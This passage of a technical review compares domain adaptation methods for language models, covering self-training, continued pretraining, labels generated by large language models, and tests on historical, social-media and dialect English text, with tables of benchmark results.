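Precision and recall fit this explanation. Self-training lowered recall in six of the seven rows. On MTSamples, recall fell from 48.0% to 39.3% while precision stayed at about 92%, so the model missed more events but was no more likely to mark one wrongly. On i2b2 2014 without types, self-training helped because the rise in precision, from 21.2% to 47.4%, outweighed the fall in recall.

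Apart from events in MTSamples, no score in the table exceeds 31.5. The best model on i2b2 2012 found only 19% of the events, and about half of what it marked was wrong, so even that model is too inaccurate for a hospital to use. Part of the problem is probably that the datasets follow different rules about what to mark, which a model cannot learn from unlabelled notes. The unadapted model's precision on events was 91.4% on MTSamples but 48.8% on i2b2 2012, although both are collections of English medical records.

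Naik and colleagues did not train a model on labelled clinical notes for comparison, so their results show which methods did better, but not how much of the gap between news and notes any of them closed.

### Product reviews and online comments

Sagawa and colleagues did include such a comparison. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, covers eight datasets, mostly of images and molecules, but two are text.

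In the Amazon dataset, the model predicts a review's star rating from its text. It trains on 245,502 labelled reviews by 1,252 people and is tested on reviews by 1,334 others. The dataset also includes 268,761 unlabelled reviews by the test reviewers. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for only a tenth of reviewers. An average could hide low accuracy for some reviewers.

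In the CivilComments dataset, the model decides whether a comment on a news article is toxic. Its score is its lowest accuracy across 16 groups of comments, defined by toxicity and by the demographic group that the comment mentions. The dataset has about 269,000 labelled comments for training and another 1.55 million unlabelled ones. Sagawa and colleagues did not try matching representations here, because the labelled and unlabelled comments came from the same distribution.

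They ran each method several times on models of BERT's generation. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Training | Amazon, 10th percentile (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 1.6 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 53.3 ± 0.0 | not run |
| Correlation alignment | 53.3 ± 0.0 | not run |
| Self-training | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 66.9 ± 2.6 |
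| Continued pretraining | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 65.7 ± 2.3 |
| True labels for the "unlabelled" text | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 69.4 ± 0.6 |

No method clearly helped. Only self-training on CivilComments scored above the unadapted model, by 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers tuned every method on labelled data from a separate validation set, which many users would not have. Most of the implementations also worked on a standard image test, where the model had to adapt from photographs to sketches.

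The last row of the table explains much of this. Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels for the text they treated as unlabelled, so they could train a model on all of it with those labels. That raised the score by only 2.2 points on Amazon and 2.8 on CivilComments. Self-training that guessed every label correctly would have done the same, so it could be expected to gain at most about two or three points. The limit is less strict for continued pretraining, which can teach a model about language in other ways.

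The datasets are therefore a weak test of whether unlabelled text can help, because there was so little to gain. There was much more to gain on satellite images, where true labels raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%. The best method without them reached only 37.8%, a small part of the possible improvement.

The main problem in the text datasets is that a model can do well on average but poorly for some groups, and more labels of the same kind did not solve it. Some reviewers may use the stars differently. One might give four stars to a product that "works perfectly" and another five, and their unlabelled reviews would not show this difference. Sagawa and colleagues add that BERT's original training text was already fairly close to reviews and comments. Hospital notes are much further from that text, so we can infer little about them from the results on Amazon reviews.

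### Tests with newer models

Both experiments used models that are now old. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, repeated part of the comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding models, which turn text into representations and come in three sizes, and with FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to finance. They froze these models, trained a small network on top to recognise positive and negative reviews of products and restaurants, and tested it on movie reviews and financial news. They tried adversarial adaptation and also maximum mean discrepancy, which directly penalises the distance between the source and target distributions.

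On movie reviews, neither method improved any model's F1 by more than 0.3 points. The results on financial news varied widely.

| Financial news, F1 | Unadapted | Adversarial | Mean discrepancy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 30.9 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.2 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.1 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 41.2 |
| FinBERT | 90.2 | 79.6 | 92.3 | 89.1 |

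Tran and colleagues conclude that matching helps when the underlying model has learned little about the target and can do harm when it has already learned a lot. Adversarial training lowered FinBERT's score by 10.6 points, perhaps because it suppressed the features that distinguish financial text. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because the financial test had only 93 examples and all results except those for the 8-billion-parameter model come from single runs.

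The largest gain also started from an unusually low score. A classifier that called every example negative would have scored about 28, so the smallest model, at 30.9, was probably giving nearly the same answer every time. The largest model scored 94.4 when the researchers adapted it to movie reviews and then to finance with all their methods combined, more than 50 points above its score in the table. Choosing one method over another made a much smaller difference.

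### Labels from a large language model

Developers can also prompt a large language model to label the target text, then train a smaller model on those labels. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) is one example. This resembles self-training, but the labels come from a model that didn't learn the task from the source data, so they won't necessarily repeat the source-trained model's mistakes. Developers can also specify in the prompt what counts as a positive example, which can't be learned from unlabelled text alone.

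Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, compared the two kinds of label on hate speech. They trained BERT on each of three English datasets of social media posts and adapted it to each of the other two, which gave six transfers. To produce labels, they asked Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 ten differently worded questions about each target post and averaged its answers. They kept the posts on which it was at least 85% confident.

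They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random hateful post above a random non-hateful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Mean AUC over six transfers |
|---|---|
| BERT, source training only | 0.672 |
| BERT, self-training | 0.647 |
| BERT, continued pretraining | 0.711 |
| BERT, trained on both other datasets | 0.731 |
| BERT, trained on Llama-3's labels | 0.861 |
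| Llama-3 itself, prompted | 0.874 |

Ordinary self-training did worst, as it had on Amazon reviews. It lowered the score in three transfers and raised it in one. In the other two, BERT's confidence scores on the target posts were all too low for self-training to begin. Training BERT on labels from Llama-3 gave by far the best adapted model, which came close to Llama-3 and took much less compute to run.

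So the source of the labels changed the ranking. The new ranking is incomplete, though, because Shubeli and colleagues did not test adversarial adaptation or instance weighting, and Tran and colleagues did not test labels from a large language model.

The quality of the labelling model matters a great deal. With a much weaker model of 1 billion parameters, 41% of the confident labels were wrong, against 22% for Llama-3, and BERT reached only 0.766. Even with Llama-3, 35% of the confident labels on one dataset, HateXplain, were wrong, nearly all because the model called posts hateful when the human annotators had not. This kind of error has little effect on AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it would matter to a moderator deciding which posts to remove.

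The datasets are also older than Llama-3 and may have been in its training data. Meta has not published that data, so Shubeli and colleagues checked the public training data of another model, OLMo, and found between a third and three fifths of the test posts there. They then tested OLMo on another dataset, leaving out any text that matched its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version still scored 0.870, so prior exposure does not seem to explain the whole result. But labeling hate speech is a familiar task for general models, and the experiment does not show that they would label hospital notes equally well.

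Shubeli and colleagues also measured what human labels would add. With 200 labelled target posts, chosen at random, BERT scored 0.765 when trained on those labels alone and 0.865 when also trained on Llama-3's labels. With 2,000 posts, the scores were 0.891 and 0.899. Llama-3's labels therefore helped a lot when there were few human labels, but added little once there were 2,000.

Human labels did not guarantee a robust model, though. In HatEval's official test set, certain hashtags occur with hate speech at a different rate than in the training posts. The prompted Llama-3 scored 0.763 on this test set, while BERT scored only 0.657 and 0.683 in the two transfers, even with 2,000 human labels added to Llama-3's labels.

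## Continued pretraining of RoBERTa in four domains

Without labelled hospital notes, continued pretraining did slightly worse on hospital notes than using the model unchanged. It has worked better when developers also have labelled examples from the target. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested that combination on RoBERTa in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, and later work has usually started from their procedure.

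### How the adaptation worked

Developers train RoBERTa by masked language modelling, in which they hide about 15% of the tokens in each passage and the model predicts them. The loss is the average of −ln p over the hidden tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.00. To lower its loss on "Aspirin ___ the enzyme", the model has to learn which verbs biochemists use there.

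Gururangan and colleagues trained four copies of the smaller version of RoBERTa, each on text from a different domain. They trained each copy for 12,500 further steps, adjusting its weights once per step after it had processed about 2,000 passages.

| Domain | Unlabelled text | Tokens (billions) | Loss on the domain, before | After | Loss on general text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 2.68 million papers | 7.55 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 1.63 |
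| Computer science | 2.22 million papers | 8.10 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| News | 11.90 million articles | 6.66 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Reviews | 24.75 million Amazon reviews | 2.11 | 2.10 | 1.93 | 2.07 |

On biomedical papers, the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 27% to 37%. On news, the loss rose slightly. RoBERTa had little left to learn there, since news articles made up 76 of the roughly 160 gigabytes of text listed in *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model. All four models also became worse at predicting text like RoBERTa's original training data, on which the loss was 1.19 before adaptation.

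None of these domains is short of text, since even the smallest collection has over two billion tokens.

### Results on eight tasks

The researchers then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the adapted models on eight English classification tasks, two from each domain. The biomedical tasks were to classify relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) and the role of each sentence in a clinical trial abstract (RCT). The computer science tasks were to classify why one paper cites another (ACL-ARC) and how scientific concepts are related (SciERC). The news tasks were to detect extreme partisanship (Hyperpartisan) and identify the topic (AGNews). The review tasks were to judge whether a review was helpful (Helpfulness) and whether it was positive (IMDB).

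The scores are F1, with standard deviations over five runs that used different random seeds.

| Task | Labelled training examples | Unadapted | Adapted to its own domain | Adapted to an irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 1.3 |
| RCT | about 180,000 | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.1 |
| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 63.0 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 66.4 ± 4.1 |
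| SciERC | 3,219 | 77.3 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.2 ± 0.9 |
| Hyperpartisan | 515 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 4.9 |
| AGNews | 115,000 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
| Helpfulness | 115,251 | 65.1 ± 3.4 | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 65.1 ± 2.8 |
| IMDB | 20,000 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.4 |

Adapting RoBERTa to each task's own domain raised scores on seven of eight tasks and left AGNews unchanged. The average gain was 2.8 points, largely because ACL-ARC gained 12.4. The other seven tasks, including AGNews, gained 1.4 points on average.

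The ACL-ARC gain is also the least certain. The test set has only 139 items in six classes, and each class counts equally, so a few items from a rare class can move the score a lot. The standard deviations do not capture this, because all five runs used the same 139 items. Gururangan and colleagues also report scores on 114 development items, separate labelled examples used to monitor training. On these, adaptation raised the score from 71.3 to 73.2, a gain of 1.9 points.

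Hyperpartisan has 65 test articles, so its gain of 1.6 points amounts to about one article. On the development set, which also has 65 articles, adaptation lowered the score from 84.0 to 79.1. The researchers replaced runs in which fine-tuning had failed on this task, so the real variation is probably larger than the table shows. ChemProt and SciERC are better evidence because they have 3,469 and 974 test items, and scores rose on both their test and development sets.

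The benefit also depends on how much labelled data there is. Adaptation raised the RCT score by only 0.4 points with the full training set, but from 79.3 to 82.5 with just 500 of those labelled sentences. With enough labelled sentences, fine-tuning probably teaches the model most of what it would have learned from the extra papers.

### Adapting to the wrong domain

Extra pretraining might improve results regardless of the text's subject. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues also fine-tuned, for each task, a model adapted to a domain that shares little vocabulary with the task's own. They used the reviews model for biomedical tasks, the news model for computer science tasks, the computer science model for news tasks and the biomedical model for review tasks.

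The model adapted to the right domain did better on all eight tasks than the one adapted to the wrong domain. Adapting to the wrong domain was usually harmful. Five scores fell below the unadapted model's, and Helpfulness stayed the same. The score fell by 2.5 points on ChemProt and by 10.2 on Hyperpartisan, though the Hyperpartisan result is again based on 65 articles.

The two exceptions were SciERC and ACL-ARC, which gained 1.9 and 3.4 points from news text. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that any additional text may sometimes be useful. The development scores give little support for that, since SciERC rose by only 0.1 points and ACL-ARC fell by 3.2. News was also the mildest of the four mismatches, raising the model's loss on computer science papers by 0.19, while the other three pairings raised the loss on the task's domain by 0.49 to 0.91.

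Picking the best domain is harder than avoiding a bad one. The news model did about as well as unadapted RoBERTa on both review tasks, perhaps because news articles include film and product reviews. *DoMIX* (2025) describes an experiment with RoBERTa models adapted to six domains and fine-tuned on six tasks, and concludes that it is often unclear which domain will help a given task most.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

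Even the right domain can be too broad for a task. ChemProt, for example, consists of abstracts from a few hand-picked categories that make up a small part of biomedicine. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tried task-adaptive pretraining, which continues masked language modelling on the task's own training text, without the labels. Because there was so little text, they made 100 passes over it, masking different tokens each time.

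| Task | Domain text | Task text | Domain text, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 0.4 |
| RCT | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| ACL-ARC | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 75.6 ± 3.8 |
| SciERC | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 81.3 ± 1.8 |
| Hyperpartisan | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 90.4 ± 5.2 | 90.0 ± 6.6 |
| AGNews | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 |
| Helpfulness | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 68.5 ± 1.9 | 68.7 ± 1.8 |
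| IMDB | 95.4 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 95.6 ± 0.1 |

Continued pretraining on task text alone improved on unadapted RoBERTa on every task. It also beat pretraining on the much larger domain collection on five tasks, though only by 0.1 points on RCT and IMDB. Pretraining on domain text and then task text gave the highest score on every task except Hyperpartisan, with an average gain of 3.5 points over unadapted RoBERTa.

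The text used for continued pretraining has to match the task closely. RoBERTa further pretrained on sentences from RCT scored 80.4 on ChemProt, below the 81.9 it scored without adaptation, although both tasks are biomedical.

Pretraining on more text from the same source helped a lot. In the version of RCT with 500 labels, pretraining on those 500 sentences alone raised the score by only half a point, to 79.8. Adding the rest of the RCT training sentences, without their labels, raised it to 83.4. Pretraining on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers gave a lower score, 82.5, although the RCT sentences took up only 27 megabytes.

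Such text is not always available, so Gururangan and colleagues also tried to find it automatically. They used a lightweight model to represent each sentence by the words it contains, then picked the sentences nearest to each task example from a sample of a million in the domain. With 500 neighbours per example, RoBERTa scored 75.5 on ACL-ARC, about the same as with the full collection of computer science papers. It scored 83.3 on ChemProt and 81.7 on RCT with 500 labels, both a little below its scores with domain adaptation.

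Some of that improvement came from having more text rather than from choosing it well. The researchers tested random selection only with 50 sentences per example. At that size, selecting by similarity beat random selection by 1.4 points on ChemProt, 0.2 on RCT and 1.0 on ACL-ARC. On ACL-ARC's development set, however, random selection scored 8.6 points higher.

### Vocabulary overlap and loss as predictors

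Before adapting the models, Gururangan and colleagues measured how many of the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain were also among the 10,000 most frequent in text similar to RoBERTa's training data. They excluded very common words such as "the". *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) reports an overlap of 27.3% for biomedicine and 19.2% for computer science. News and reviews overlapped much more. Gururangan and colleagues expected adaptation to help most where the overlap was lowest.

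The average gains roughly fit this. They were 8.0 points for the two computer science tasks, 1.4 for the two biomedical tasks, 0.9 for reviews and 0.8 for news. But both computer science tasks had few labels and both review tasks had many, so these averages cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of scarce labels.

The change in loss predicted task gains less well. Loss fell more for biomedicine than for computer science, yet the computer science tasks gained more. The change in loss also cannot explain why ChemProt gained 2.3 points and RCT 0.4, since both used the same adapted model.

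In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) studied a different kind of overlap, between the adaptation text and the task. They adapted BERT to seven collections and tested each version on nine tasks. They trained simple classifiers on the model's representations, using 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, instead of fine-tuning the whole model. Matching text helped most, while text from other domains sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. They also calculated what share of the task's distinct words and short phrases appeared in the adaptation text. The rank correlation between this share and the gain from adaptation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both put every case in the same order. Part of this correlation may reflect size, because the collections ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words and larger collections cover more phrases.

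### Later tests on encoder models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which turn text into representations instead of writing it. The best replication of task-adaptive pretraining on an encoder model is in Dubey's *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024), which used 25 classification tasks with only 50 or 100 labels each. Dubey drew new samples between 20 and 100 times per task, which makes the averages far less dependent on a lucky test set. BERT gained between 3.5 and 6.2 points on average, depending on the amount of data. Averaged over all settings and over both BERT and GPT-2, a left-to-right model, scores fell on only two tasks, by less than a point each.

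Gains can be much smaller when the model already does well. Ladkat et al. (2022), in *Towards Simple and Efficient Task-Adaptive Pre-training for Text Classification*, tested BERT on four tasks where it already scored about 90% or more. Three scores rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points and one fell by 0.6.

In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) adapted several encoders to this domain by training them on 3.3 billion tokens of bug reports, programmers' questions and similar text. One was ModernBERT, a newer encoder that can process much longer documents. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 software engineering tasks and seven tests of general language understanding.

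| Model | Software tasks, before | After | General tests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 71.6 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 55.1 |
| BERT large | 62.6 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 71.1 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 57.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.3 |
| ModernBERT base | 70.9 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| ModernBERT large | 72.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

The three base models gained 1.4 to 2.6 points on software tasks but lost nearly as much or more on general language. None of the software gains in the table was consistent enough across tasks to pass Peña and Herbold's statistical test, although BERT base did pass after training on 11.7 billion tokens. The biggest gains look doubtful because unadapted BERT large and RoBERTa large scored far below their smaller versions, which suggests that some of their fine-tuning runs failed, and Peña and Herbold used a single seed. They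 think the gains were small because the models had probably already seen a lot of public text from GitHub and Stack Overflow.

Continued pretraining on biomedical text still gives a modest benefit. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart. In English, ordinary masked training on about 10 billion tokens raised the average score over 11 tasks from 74.9 to 77.3, and five times as much text brought it only to 77.7. In French, the average over eight tasks rose from 56.7 to 58.9.

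Touchent and de la Clergerie got more from the same French text by changing the training objective. They used left-to-right modelling for most of the training, so that the model learned from every token and not just the masked ones, then returned briefly to masked training. This raised the French average to 61.6, but the English average only to 77.8 with the smaller collection. They attribute the difference to the base models, since the English one had probably seen biomedical papers already and the French one had not.

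A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. *CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) adapted encoders to cardiology in seven European languages and measured pseudo-perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss when each token is hidden in turn. Pseudo-perplexity fell by up to a factor of eight, but F1 for finding diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications changed by at most four points, and the benefit was mostly in languages whose base models had seen little biomedical text. A general multilingual model fine-tuned on labelled examples in all seven languages, without further pretraining on cardiology, did better in nearly every case, by up to 13 points over the best single-language model. Those labelled examples were translations of the same 508 Spanish case reports, so the advantage might be smaller for a hospital whose notes differ from published case reports.

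## Historical, social-media and dialect text

Much of the text that models handle poorly is in a well-resourced language but does not read like edited modern prose. A letter from 1590, a tweet and a conversation in Indian English are all in English, but each differs from an encyclopaedia article in spelling, style or grammar. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) found that continued pretraining on Early Modern English and on Twitter raised scores on both, with labels from modern text only. Naik and colleagues later found that continued pretraining slightly lowered scores on hospital notes in the same kind of setting.

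### Early Modern English

English writers of the 15th to 17th centuries had no fixed spelling. They wrote "vnto" and "hym", capitalised ordinary nouns, and used words that have since fallen out of use, such as "thee" and "hath". BERT's pretraining text dates from the late 20th century onwards. Han and Eisenstein trained BERT on modern English to tag parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and then ran it on a historical collection. It tagged "thee" wrongly in 216 of 272 cases.

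The AdaptaBERT method adds one step before training on labels. BERT first does masked language modelling on about 1.5 million tokens of unlabelled Early Modern English, mixed with up to the same amount of modern text. It then learns to tag from the modern labels as before. The procedure took under 13 hours on one consumer graphics card. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "unseen" words are those missing from the modern labelled data.

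| Training | Early Modern English | Seen words | Unseen words | Modern English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern labels, BERT's weights frozen | 77.7 | 83.7 | 61.0 | 91.4 |
| Modern labels, all weights trained | 85.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| AdaptaBERT | 89.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 98.2 |
| Historical labels | 98.8 | – | – | 92.4 |

Adaptation improved the tagger's score by 4.5 points. Nearly all of the gain came on words missing from the labelled training data, where the error rate fell from 28.9% to 13.2%. About 82% of the occurrences of these words in the test set were words that also appear in the unlabelled historical text. BERT could therefore learn that "hym" appears in the same contexts as "him", so a tagger trained on "him" could handle both.

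AdaptaBERT still scored nine points below a model trained on historical labels, and most of that difference came from familiar words. The two collections follow different tagging rules. For example, the historical one sometimes tags "to" as a preposition, while the modern one gives it its own tag. The words "to", "all" and "that" account for about 18% of AdaptaBERT's errors. As with the hospital notes, these rules could not be learned from unlabelled text.

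The different rules also make the last column harder to interpret. Training on historical labels lowered accuracy on modern English to 92.4%. Han and Eisenstein describe this drop as forgetting, but some of it must come from the model applying historical rules to modern text. AdaptaBERT's accuracy on modern English did not fall.

One possible reason this worked when continued pretraining on hospital notes did not is that old spelling doesn't change the right answer. "Hym" is a pronoun just as "him" is, whereas in some of the hospital tasks, what counted as an entity also changed. Mixing in modern text may also have limited forgetting. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

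### Large language models on historical text

A developer can now put the tagging rules in a prompt. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested this on 15 English letters from 1690 to 1784, using a scheme with 139 tags. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached about 97% accuracy, and the smallest model prompted for this task, with 27 billion parameters, came within 2.5 points of it. On the same letters, Saario-Ramsay and colleagues had reported 94.3% for CLAWS, a conventional tagger, and 92.3% for fine-tuned language models of up to 72 billion parameters.

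The advantage was largest on irregular writing. On a letter by a lower-class woman, the best prompted model scored 96.3%, the best fine-tuned model 84.2% and CLAWS 77.4%.

This is good evidence that prompting a strong general model can beat fine-tuning a weaker one, but it doesn't compare using target labels with not using them, because the prompts included a full guide to the tags with examples and, in some runs, all the labelled training letters. Including the letters instead of the guide left accuracy about the same but improved macro F1, which counts rare tags equally with common ones, by about 10%. The headline scores are also the best of many runs on the test data, which inflates them slightly.

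Prompting did similarly well at modernising the spelling of texts from 1500 to 1650, with a best score of 98.0%. Copying the input unchanged would score about 74%, because that share of the words needed no change. Model size mattered more for Old English. The best models scored about 98% at deciding whether an ambiguous noun was singular or plural, while the 27-billion-parameter model scored 61%.

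Fine-tuning still outperforms prompting when both use the same model. Schöffel and Garces Arias (2026), in *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*, tagged medieval Occitan, Catalan and French with two open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion). The models averaged 77.8% with prompting, 85.2% when fine-tuned on each variety separately, and 88.0% when fine-tuned on all three together.

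The choice of extra training data made a large difference. For Occitan, adding the Catalan data raised accuracy from 80.1% to 89.3%, while adding the French data raised it only to 80.3%. Size is probably part of the reason, since the Catalan collection has 59,359 tokens and the French one has 2,443. Accuracy on French was highest with Catalan added, at 93.1%, and fell to 88.2% when Occitan was added as well. That is slightly below the 89.4% of UDPipe, an existing tagger used without any adaptation. The French test set has only about 490 tokens, so one percentage point is about five tokens.

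*Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models* (Zhang and Colavizza, 2025) found that prompting DeepSeek-V3 was usually less accurate than using systems that other teams had trained on labelled historical text. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's average F1 from 43.4 to between 55 and 56, but three or five examples did slightly worse than one. On the test sets, it scored 57.9 against 79.4 for the best trained system on German newspapers, 59.5 against 80.8 on French ones and 56.1 against 63.0 on English ones. It scored higher than the trained systems on only one dataset. The test sets often have only about 20 documents. The model dates from March 2025, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

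Adaptation and retrieval can complement each other. *Leveraging External Knowledge for Historical Document Restoration via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on filling in missing characters in damaged documents. A small model trained from scratch on the task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary characters, but general models given retrieved reference material beat the small model on names. The best system overall was a 32-billion-parameter model that used both fine-tuning and retrieval.

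### Tweets

In their second test, Han and Eisenstein trained BERT to find names using labelled news articles, then tested it on tweets. Without continued pretraining, its F1 was 57.7. Continued pretraining on a small set of tweets raised this to 58.9, and adding a million more tweets raised it to 60.0. A model trained on labelled tweets scored 64.3, so the unlabelled tweets closed about a third of the gap, about the same share as in Early Modern English.

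Including the test tweets in the unlabelled text raised F1 to 62.8. Those tweets came from a narrow period and concerned shootings and cybersecurity incidents, so the model could become familiar with the names it would later have to find. This is reasonable for a researcher with a fixed archive, but the score gives little evidence of how a deployed system would perform on future posts.

Little recent evidence shows whether tweet-adapted models are still worth using. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) measured the sentiment of tweets about research papers with GPT-4 and a RoBERTa model trained on 124 million tweets. The RoBERTa model classified 78.3% of the tweets as neutral and agreed closely with GPT-4o mini when the prompt defined the categories. This agreement suggests that the much cheaper RoBERTa model may be good enough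 for this purpose, but it does not show which model is more accurate.

In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked general models 470 questions about collections of tweets, such as what share of them were negative. Performance fell noticeably once a collection exceeded 500 tweets, especially on questions that required counting. None of the models was adapted to tweets, so these results also leave open whether adaptation helps.

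The most direct comparison is still Shubeli and colleagues' study of hate speech, in which prompted Llama-3 did far better than BERT with continued pretraining and only slightly worse than BERT trained on 2,000 labelled target posts. The large improvement in general models since Llama-3 favours prompting, but the study covers only one task in one language.

### Genre classifiers that learn topic instead

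A genre classifier should recognise a set of instructions whatever its topic. But genres tend to have typical topics. If the FAQs in a training set are mostly about hurricanes and tax, a classifier can do well by looking for words about those topics, and will then miss an FAQ about gardening.

Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured how much damage this does. They collected texts in six genres: opinion articles, instructions, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopaedia articles and product reviews. They scored each text on 25 topics using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. For each topic, they trained one classifier on the texts most concerned with it and another on the texts least concerned with it, using equal numbers of texts from every genre. They tested both on new texts about the topic.

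The figures are F1 for the larger version of RoBERTa, averaged over the 25 topics.

| Training texts per genre | On topic | Off topic | Off topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

Changing the topic lowered scores by 16 points with 1,000 texts per genre and by 30 points with 100. A thousand off-topic texts per genre helped only slightly more than 30 on-topic ones.

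The last column shows an attempt to repair this without labelled texts on the new topic. Roussinov and Sharoff trained six small text generators, one per genre, to write a text from ten keywords. They then gave every generator keywords from unlabelled texts on the target topic. The keywords of one album review, for instance, produced an imitation encyclopaedia entry, forum question, review and opinion piece, all loosely about music. Adding the generated texts to the training set makes words like "album" less useful for guessing the genre.

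The synthetic texts recovered 13% to 24% of the loss, depending on the amount of training data. Synthetic texts written without keywords from the new topic made almost no difference, and shuffling the genre labels removed the benefit, so the gain seems to come from separating topic from genre.

The effect of adding synthetic text varied by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, F1 rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software but fell from 93.8 to 88.5 on business. It fell on eight of the 25 topics, and the classifier had already scored above 84 on six of those. This suggests that crude synthetic text is mainly worth adding when transfer has clearly failed.

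Two features of the design probably affect the size of the gap. Comparing the most and least relevant texts exaggerates the change of topic a typical user would meet. Each genre also came from a single source, with all the reviews from Amazon, so a classifier may partly have learned to recognise the website. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation and used random extracts to reduce this problem.

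They also gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify a new text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones, where guessing would give 50%. People scored about 88%. The test covered only 72 combinations of genres and topic and used the early 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current models. The test does show that badly chosen examples in a prompt can cause the same confusion as those in a training set.

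### Dialects of English

Researchers often test language models on a dialect by rewriting existing tests in that dialect. *VALUE* (2022) introduced rules that turn standard American English into African American English without changing the meaning, so both versions of a question have the same answer. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) applied a later version of these rules to three sets of questions, and three large language models nearly always did worse on the non-standard versions.

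The same rules can supply training data. *TADA* (2023) uses pairs of original and rewritten sentences to train an adapter that brings their representations closer. A developer can then combine this adapter with task adapters trained on standard English. *DADA* (2023) trains nearly 200 adapters, one for each rule, and a layer that combines them to suit five dialects. *TADA* reports consistent improvements on a rewritten version of GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. But when the same kind of rules produces both the training and test sentences, gains may not carry over to real speakers, who use dialect features selectively and differ in vocabulary.

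In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) used real text instead. They continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on general instructions. The table compares scores on GLUE in standard English with scores on the African American English version from *VALUE*, before and after both stages.

| Model | Standard, before | Standard, after | Dialect, before | Dialect, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
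|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

The gap between standard English and dialect scores narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect. Llama's gap shrank mostly because the model got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both. A smaller gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless the dialect score also rises.

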